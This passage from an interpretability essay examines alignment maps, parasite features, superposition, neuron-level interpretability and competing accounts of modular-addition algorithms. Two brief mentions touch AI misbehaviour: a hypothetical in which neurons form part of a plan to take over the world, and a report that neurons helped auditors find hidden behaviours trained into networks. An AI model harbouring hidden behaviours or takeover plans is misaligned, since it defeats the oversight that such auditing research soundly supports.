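The usual justification for the restriction is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store information along directions in activation space or in flat subspaces made up of several directions. This is reasonable to expect because a neuron's weighted sum can pick out information that lies along a direction in a single step. Geiger and colleagues accept a similar argument from neuroscience as a decent heuristic.

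But networks also apply non-linear functions, so they don't have to store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the position in the sequence. They add that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues cite research that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix inside language models. These arrangements may count against a strict reading of the linear representation hypothesis, but some researchers allow features with several dimensions as long as they can be added and scaled.

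It is hard to test the hypothesis with a method that assumes it. In the largest Pythia network, the IIA of linear maps rose during training along with the network's own performance, whereas the IIA of an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. This suggests that linear maps reflect something the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the computation.

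They call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who insist on linear maps may miss information that a network stores non-linearly, but those who drop the restriction have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

### Spurious features under linear maps

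Linear maps can also mislead. In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described *interpretability illusions*, which arise when an intervention combines two directions. One direction distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary between inputs but would change the output if activated. Intervening along a direction between the two uses the difference in the first to activate the second. This changes the output, so the intervention appears to have found a variable that the network uses.

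Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it involves a direction that later layers ignore. Suppose a network copies its input to two neurons, but later layers read only one of them. The network stores the input along the diagonal between the two neurons, so swapping activations along that diagonal is a fair test, even though half of the change has no effect. If one neuron copied the input and the other were always 0, the same swap would create an illusion. So we can't detect an illusion from the direction of the swap alone. We also have to know how the network normally uses that direction.

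Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend the worry to directions that the network does use. They start with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but gives it no outgoing connections, so the network behaves exactly as before. They ask whether an alignment map could still make it seem that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

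To see how it could, write the activations as two numbers, with the gender neuron first and the direction that controls the verb second. Suppose the verb is plural when the second number is positive, and that "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). Both subjects are singular, so the network continues both with "is". A swap of one coordinate under a linear map always has the form

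new = base + [*r* · (source − base)] *w*

where *r* is the direction the map reads from, *w* is the direction it writes to, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same direction. If we choose the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the difference between them is (2, 0) and the swap adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), so the network now continues "the man" with "are". The gender neuron seems to control the verb, although deleting it would change nothing.

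A rotation can do this only if the groups are far apart compared with the distance to the point where the verb changes. In this example, no rotation within the plane can raise the second number by more than 1, so if it started at −5, the verb would stay singular. A general linear map doesn't have this limit, because *r* and *w* can differ as long as *r* · *w* = 1. With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 3), the swap adds (2, 6), which raises the second number from −5 to 1. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, moving along another changes the output, and the groups are compact enough. They call the result a *parasite feature*.

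The gender example has a weakness, though, because strict causal abstraction would reject its algorithm. Strict causal abstraction covers ordinary runs as well as swaps. If femininity made verbs plural, the network would continue "the woman" with "are" in an ordinary run, and it doesn't. The proof has a similar gap. It shows that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged, but the unchanged output is correct only if it already agreed with the algorithm. Parasite features are therefore most worrying when the network does the task well.

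Addition is an example. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, carry the one and get 91. If Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights, stores the carry as a variable, then copying that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Earlier research couldn't find the carry using rotations alone. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues followed the rotation with a linear map on just two of the coordinates, copying the variable produced the expected answers with high accuracy.

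Three further results suggest that the feature was a parasite:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When the same method looked for the real connection between singular subjects and singular verbs, the two directions could be aligned.
- Removing the two dimensions reduced the network's accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. Self-repair could hide a larger effect, so this isn't conclusive.
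- The method could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. Nobody thinks that carrying a one makes the network add 3.

The last result is the most damaging because it shows that the method would have succeeded whether or not the hypothesis was true. The network may still store a carry variable non-linearly.

The same kind of map also linked gender to verbs in Pythia, where it did better than rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46. Sutter, Yao and colleagues leave open whether the rotations also picked out parasites. If they did, restricting researchers to rotations would not be a safe remedy.

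The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be causally independent, which Sutter, Yao and colleagues define only informally. The method can't determine whether they are independent, so researchers have to judge this themselves. We can tell that gender and verb number are unrelated because we know English grammar, but in a task that nobody understands yet, researchers may not know which features ought to be connected.

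### Simplicity and generalisation

Another remedy is to prefer the simplest map that works. The Pythia results give this some support. Non-linear maps with only one or two layers improved as training progressed, as the linear maps did, and eventually reached 100 per cent. The complexity a map needs therefore seems to depend on how much of the computation the network itself does.

But researchers would still have to decide how to trade accuracy against complexity. They faced the same problem with *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of showing what the network has learned. Researchers proposed several ways to penalise complex probes, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. A penalty would also do little against the parasite in the addition task, because its map was barely more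 complex than a rotation.

Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching the question through generalisation and prediction. This has a clear advantage over a rule about the form of the map, because people usually want an explanation so that they can make predictions. It also deals well with lookup tables, which have no entries for new inputs. For example, the test with new names distinguished the trained network from the untrained one even when the map was non-linear.

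Generalisation to new inputs doesn't rule out parasites, however. In another experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a sentence control the sentiment that Llama attributed to it, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. They then tested it on sentences with new nouns and adjectives. Turning "breakfast" into "concert", or the reverse, still multiplied the odds of the target sentiment over the other by 37 on average, although the adjectives should have determined the sentiment. Llama groups new nouns by topic as it does the old ones, so a spurious link between topic and sentiment carries over to them.

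Predictions are more useful here if they cover evidence other than swaps. If Llama relied on the two dimensions to carry the one, removing them should have caused errors in many sums. Anyone who had predicted this in advance would have had reason to doubt the explanation when the prediction failed, despite its high score on swaps. The test is principled because it follows from the causal claim and doesn't require a view about which maps look natural.

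Researchers still have to decide which new cases should count, such as whether new sentences are enough or the names must be new too. The algorithm treats all names alike, so a mapping that works only for certain names has not captured it. But the algorithm doesn't cover sentences with three people or the same story in Spanish. If the mapping failed on these, researchers would have to judge whether they were similar enough to the original sentences for the failure to matter.

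## Whether one neuron stands for one concept

The most literal version of the one-to-one standard assumes that each concept has its own neuron, so researchers can read a network's neurons directly, without an alignment map. A network that recognises cats, for example, would have a neuron that is active whenever the input involves a cat and at no other time. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, early interpretability researchers hoped for neurons like this but soon decided that they didn't exist. In late 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and at Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

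### Three concepts in two neurons

A *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, described in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons and letting the patterns overlap.

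Two neurons can hold three concepts if the patterns point in directions 120 degrees apart. (Activations can be negative here, as they can in many recent language models.)

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bread | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read off a concept, a later neuron uses the numbers in that concept's row as its weights and replaces a negative total with zero. When only a car is present, the totals are

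cat: 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0

car: (−0.5) × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1

bread: (−0.5) × (−0.5) + (−0.87) × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0

All three readings are right, although neither neuron stands for a single concept. When a cat and a car appear together, the two neurons' activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the network detects both the cat and the car at half strength. When all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects none of them.

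The scheme therefore works only if the concepts seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, a concept that is present appears without any of the others 98 per cent of the time. Representing more concepts with the same neurons makes confusion more likely. Astral Codex Ten gives an example with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple".

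### Learning a dictionary of features

Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, and looked for better ones. The main tool was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to copy the first network's activations by adding up entries from a dictionary. Each entry is a direction **d**ᵢ of length 1, and on each input it has a strength *f*ᵢ of zero or more. Training adjusts the dictionary to make

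|**x** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

as small as possible, where **x** is the list of activations. The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty for using many entries, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

The three rows of the table would make an ideal dictionary for the two neurons, because each concept on its own needs only one entry. Unlike the neurons, the entries would correspond one to one with concepts.

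However, the best set of entries depends on how many the dictionary can have. Suppose cats and cars often appear together. The three-entry dictionary needs two entries at strength 1 to describe the activations 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary could include a fourth entry for "cat with car" that points in the direction of those activations. That entry alone would reproduce them equally well, with a penalty of λ. The network would then seem to have four features instead of three, even though it hasn't changed.

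Sparse autoencoders gave inconsistent results in practice too. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same network and got different features, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature researchers had labelled "God", for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text. A dictionary of features can still be useful, and some researchers build replacement networks from one. But if another dictionary fits the same activations equally well, a defender of the one-to-one standard can't claim that either contains the network's real parts.

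Researchers had also preferred learned features because only a few are active at a time. This advantage now looks smaller, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. They also used these neurons to trace circuits.

### The cat and car neuron again

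Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons had looked polysemantic because of weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks, not because of superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-authored the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous. When he looked again at the images that activate it, he decided within seconds that it responds to V shapes. Both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are pointed.

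Other images fit this description. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A full account would also have to cover the cat legs in the original description.

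Cammarata attributes most remaining cases to *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron comes to detect more and more related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a network could arrange its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so two concepts sharing a neuron would mean very little.

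The two explanations make different predictions about small networks. If superposition were the cause, each neuron in a smaller network should represent more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that the small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is better evidence than a new description of one neuron, because the result could have contradicted his view. But it comes from redesigned image networks, and it still relies on a judgement about which concepts are related.

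### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata's best-known estimate, from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, is that roughly 90 per cent of *neuron poles* have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

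A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either positive or negative. There is good reason to count the poles separately, because they can have different functions. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the stream of values that later layers take as input. A negative activation therefore adds the opposite of what a positive one adds.

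But counting poles also makes a high score easier to reach. In the example with three concepts, neuron 1 is positive only for cats and negative for both cars and bread, while neuron 2 is positive only for cars and negative only for bread. Three of the four poles, or 75 per cent, respond to only one concept, although the network is in superposition by design and neither neuron has a single meaning. Even a score of 90 per cent doesn't rule out superposition by itself.

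As thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison either. A better comparison uses the network from the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 of them with modern AI tools and now thinks about 70 per cent have one main meaning. With a sample of that size, chance would usually shift the figure by no more than about four percentage points. The network hasn't changed since 2023, so almost all of the increase must come from better tools or a looser definition of "one meaning".

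With better tools, some neurons that seemed polysemantic clearly turn out to respond to one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". Anyone who couldn't decode them would have called the neuron polysemantic.

### One concept or a family of them

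According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

All the images could at least share a V shape, and people can use that property to predict which new images will activate the neuron. But Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If only the shape mattered, a cat's face would activate the neuron no more than any other equally sharp V. If cats and cars have an extra effect, "V shapes, especially cats and cars" is a more accurate description, but less obviously one concept. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by varying an image's shape and subject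 independently.

The claim that a neuron stands for one concept is harder to defend for the "iy" neuron. "Diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common except their connection to "diy". The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the word "game" works like this, because games resemble each other in overlapping ways but no feature is common to all of them.

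A third neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to steam engines and stories of other voyages. The table shows how three possible definitions of "one concept" apply to these neurons.

| What activates the neuron | One everyday category | One shared property | A chain of related things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces, car fronts, the corner of a pool table | No | Yes | Yes |
| "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | No | No | Yes |
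| The *Titanic*, other voyages, steam engines | No | No | Yes |
| Neurons with one concept | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The threshold also matters. If weak activations don't count, the *Titanic* neuron meets all three definitions. The same choices would affect the result for Qwen3-32B. If a third of the poles with one main job had offshoots, and each offshoot counted as a separate concept, the figure would fall from 90 to 60 per cent. If two related jobs counted as one, it would rise to 97 per cent.

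Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on these choices and doesn't think it matters much. He cares more about why things share a neuron. This is reasonable, since a family of related meanings would be evidence against superposition even if nobody could agree on how many concepts it contained. But people can find some relation between almost any two things, just as Newman found that any four objects stand in some relation with the structure of traffic lights.

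Researchers could check this by showing people either inputs that activate one neuron or a list that combines inputs from two randomly chosen neurons, without saying which, and asking whether the items are related. If people also found a common theme in most of the combined lists, the 90 per cent figure would be weak evidence that each neuron stands for one concept.

"One job" can also be very specific. Cammarata mentions a neuron that tracks the feeling of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No everyday word describes this feeling, so a researcher who looked for a neuron for each concept on a list of familiar ones would miss it. A network's neurons might each correspond to one concept without those concepts matching ours.

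### Judging a neuron by what it does

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, avoids some of these problems. Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, so they describe its computational role instead. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

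They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested what another AI system could predict from it. The system could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because the description "dogs" would be enough to pick out a passage that activates a neuron for poodles. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much but not all of what the neurons contribute.

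In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a network's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

The two-neuron example shows why this result counts against superposition. When only a car is present, neuron 1 has an activation of −0.5 and adds 0.25 to the readings for both "car" and "bread". Neuron 2 adds 0.75 to "car" and subtracts 0.75 from "bread", which removes the error. Across the three single-concept inputs, the neurons are active five times, and in two of these cases (40 per cent) a neuron adds to two unrelated concepts. In a large network, though, thousands of neurons could share the unwanted contributions, and each contribution might be too small to notice.

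Judging neurons by their output also changes which ones seem to have a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" when the text is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords. The two topics have nothing else in common, so the neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. An automated description based on what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

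Even if every neuron had one meaning, a concept could still involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a network get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This is a problem for the literal one-to-one standard, which requires the fact to have its own neuron. A defender could treat the whole group as one part, as constructive abstraction allows, but would then be giving up the claim that one neuron stands for one concept.

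### From single neurons to a whole network

Nanda also objects that people may partly understand what each neuron does without getting a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve many more than two neurons.

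The toy network with the output *y* = *a* − 2*b* also shows that people need to know how the neurons combine as well as what each one means. If the weight on *b* were −1 instead of −2, each neuron would still mean the same thing, but the network would check for at least one input rather than exactly one.

Tigges and colleagues' work on modes partly addresses this, because it traces the connections around each neuron. They also report that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment, since switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations raised the network's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The network, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a *mixture-of-experts* network, which sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of its many groups of neurons. The 92.2 per cent covers only those groups. When the group that is always on is included, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are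 not already clean, part 1*, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the network's active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent.

inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 networks need to keep the increase in error to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest network to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many descriptions for every token, although AI agents might. Larger networks may therefore have neurons that are easier to understand one at a time but behaviour that takes more of them to explain. Cammarata is more optimistic and expects each neuron that researchers understand to make the others easier to interpret, like words in a crossword.

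Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers so far understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading networks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Partial knowledge can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in networks given extra training. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

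Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more attention to near-term safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and to describing networks at different levels of abstraction.

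## Similarity: when two accounts describe the same mechanism

Researchers can know what most of a network's neurons do and still disagree about which algorithm it runs. For example, one group found two different algorithms in small networks that add numbers the way people add hours on a clock, and another group later concluded that both were versions of one algorithm. Isomorphism can't settle the disagreement by itself, because two structures are either isomorphic or they aren't. Similarity comes in degrees, so two accounts of a network can be alike in some respects and different in others, but researchers then have to decide which respects count.

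### Respects and degrees

In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, the philosopher Ronald Giere (2004) argues that a model represents part of the world only when a scientist uses it to do so for some purpose, usually by claiming that certain features of the two are similar to a certain degree. James Watson built his model of DNA from tin and cardboard, but the materials were not part of the claimed similarity. The angles in the model weren't exactly those in DNA, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix.

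One thing may need two models. Physicists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study how particles drift in it, and as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes. Giere sees no conflict between the two models, but he thinks the molecular one has the better claim to describe what water really is, because it can in principle explain why the fluid model works, whereas the fluid model can't explain the drifting particles.

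The best-known objection to similarity comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Any two things are alike in some respect, so we learn nothing from being told only that they are similar. A red square is like a green square in shape and like a red circle in colour, and nothing about the three objects determines which likeness matters more. That depends on each person's interests. At an airport, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passenger about where it is going.

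Giere agrees that anything resembles anything else in countless respects, so he wants scientists to specify which respects they mean. But they could choose only the ones that suit them. For example, someone defending a bad explanation of a network could cite only the answers that the explanation predicts correctly.

### Counting the differences too

It is harder to cheat if the differences count against the model. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, proposes a score that works like this, which he adapted from psychology. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, had compared things by listing their features instead of measuring a distance between them. One reason was that his subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. In its simplest form, Weisberg's score is

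similarity = shared / (shared + only in the model + only in the target)

Each term is the total weight of the features in that group, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Hesse called the shared features the positive analogy.

Weisberg divides features into *attributes*, which are states and patterns, and *mechanisms*, which are the rules that produce them. His example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a chessboard and moved a coin to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up in separate clusters, as people do in Philadelphia. But Philadelphia isn't a perfect grid, and its residents don't all follow one simple rule. If the aim is to show how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences, only the attributes need to match, and the mechanisms can have zero weight.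 Someone who wants to know why Philadelphia is segregated has to give the mechanisms a lot of weight.

It isn't obvious what it means for a model and its target to share a feature. In *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, Khosrowi finds serious problems with three possible answers: that the two features are identical, close enough in quantity, or sufficiently similar. The third, for example, relies on the notion of similarity that the score was supposed to explain.

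### Adding hours by rotation

*Modular addition* gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the *modulus*. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do modular addition with a modulus of 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. The transformer learned to add nearly all of the other pairs correctly, and the researchers worked out how it did so.

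The network's method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, with 12 counted as 0. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines them with the standard formulas for adding angles:

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

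This is the point at 30 degrees, or one o'clock. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, on the opposite side.

A lead of 0.13 over the neighbours is small, so the network repeats the calculation on several circles with different spacings, or *frequencies*, and adds up the scores. Suppose a second circle puts 150 degrees between one hour and the next. The neighbours score −0.87 on this circle, which cancels their 0.87 on the first. The right answer totals 2, and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, total 1.

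Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies in their network. Removing these five reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. A formula with only the five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5 per cent of the variation is therefore a real difference between the account and the network, but it matters very little to someone who wants to know how the network gets its answers right.

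### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the *clock* and found that other networks used a different one. The clock has to multiply numbers from different inputs, which attention lets a transformer do. When they trained a network with constant attention and a modulus of 59, it learned a method they called the *pizza*.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock again. All pairs of hours that add up to 1 have averages on the same line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line, so the lines divide the circle into slices. Some averages for pairs that add up to 1 lie on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees, but doubling 195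 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30 degrees.

The network can approximately double an angle without multiplying, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Two neurons can compute an absolute value, since |*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

But the pizza has trouble with hours on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. More generally, the scores shrink as the inputs get further apart. If θ is the angle between a possible answer and the right one, the two methods give it these scores:

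clock: cos θ

pizza: |cos(half the angle between the inputs)| × cos θ

The pizza's score for the right answer is 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. The clock's score is 1 in both cases.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test which method a network had learned. A pizza uses only the average of the two inputs' positions, so a small change to either position should affect its output in the same way. In a clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. They also measured *distance irrelevance*, which is low if the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are.

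| Test | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the responses to changes in the two inputs | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

The best evidence comes from an intervention that left only one circle in the constant-attention network. The network's accuracy dropped to zero for inputs at certain distances from each other, while the accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the distance.

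The pizza formula then accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The 75 per cent is weak evidence for a clock because the two formulas overlap a great deal. Even if a network followed the pizza formula exactly, the clock formula would account for 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variation in its scores.

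Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set between constant and ordinary. As the setting moved towards ordinary attention, the networks' method changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock, though some networks may have used one method on some circles and the other on the rest. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles.

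### One algorithm behind both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after an old result that lets people split a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from the sum's remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. Dividing by 4 also leaves 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

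This doesn't work for a modulus of 59, which is prime. But a neuron can respond to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the groups overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. In both clocks and pizzas, they could describe almost every neuron in the first layer after attention as one wave in the first input plus one wave in the second. When they replaced neurons with such waves, the networks still got every answer right under a wide range of training conditions.

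They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a maze by trying the nearest places first. Programmers can write it with different data structures and get very different machine code, but it is still the same algorithm. On this view, Zhong and colleagues could be right about the details, and there would still be a single algorithm at a higher level.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock doesn't arise naturally in training. After attention, a clock should have only the sum of the angles left, so each pair of inputs should map to a point on a circle. But when they examined a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, they found that the pairs filled a disc, as they do in a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

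This is strong evidence against the original description of the clock, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are the same. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the test that compares responses to the two inputs, it still separated most, but not all, of the networks with ordinary attention from those with constant attention. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks respond to the sum of the inputs, as the clock account predicts. Such a network seems to begin like a pizza and end with scores more like a clock's.

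Research published in 2026 hasn't settled the question. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) extends the clock to modular multiplication. It cites the clock and the pizza as two solutions to one task, but also notes their later unification. Other studies describe differences that few people would count as differences in algorithm. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks with enough neurons can add perfectly even if they use square waves instead of smooth ones.

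### Scoring the clock and the pizza

Weisberg's score can show what the disagreement depends on. The target here is a network with ordinary attention, as described in the two sets of experiments.

| Feature of the network | Kind | Clock account | Pizza account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places each number on a circle | Mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Adds up scores from several circles | Mechanism | Yes | Yes |
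| Pairs of inputs fill a disc after attention | Mechanism | No, they lie on a circle | Yes |
| Responds differently to changes in the two inputs | Attribute | Yes | No, it responds alike |
| Score for the right answer hardly depends on distance | Attribute | Yes | No, it falls |

Each "no" counts twice in the denominator, because the account lacks a feature of the network and has a different one in its place. With equal weights, the clock account shares four features and has one "no", so its score is 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. The pizza account shares three features and has two "no"s, so its score is 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43.

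If mechanisms count three times as much as attributes, the clock account scores 8/(8 + 6), or 0.57, and the pizza account scores 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69. The ranking has changed, although the facts are the same. If mechanisms count twice as much, the two accounts tie at 0.6.

The result also depends on how we divide up the features. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think both attributes in the table measure whether the neurons' waves for the two inputs are in step. If we count them as a single feature, the accounts tie even with equal weights. If we count only the first two rows, both accounts score 1, which is roughly how McCracken and colleagues see it.

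Goodman could take all this as proof that similarity depends on who is judging. The usual reply is that a purpose determines which features are relevant, and experiments can then show how much each one matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know which sums a network would get wrong if it lost all but one of its circles. The effect of distance is then crucial, and removing the circles shows that constant-attention networks have this weakness and ordinary ones don't. An engineer who only wants to estimate how many frequencies a network needs for a modulus of 1,000 can treat the two kinds of network as the same. Neither engineer can decide arbitrarily how much each feature matters, because the interventions would expose a bad choice.

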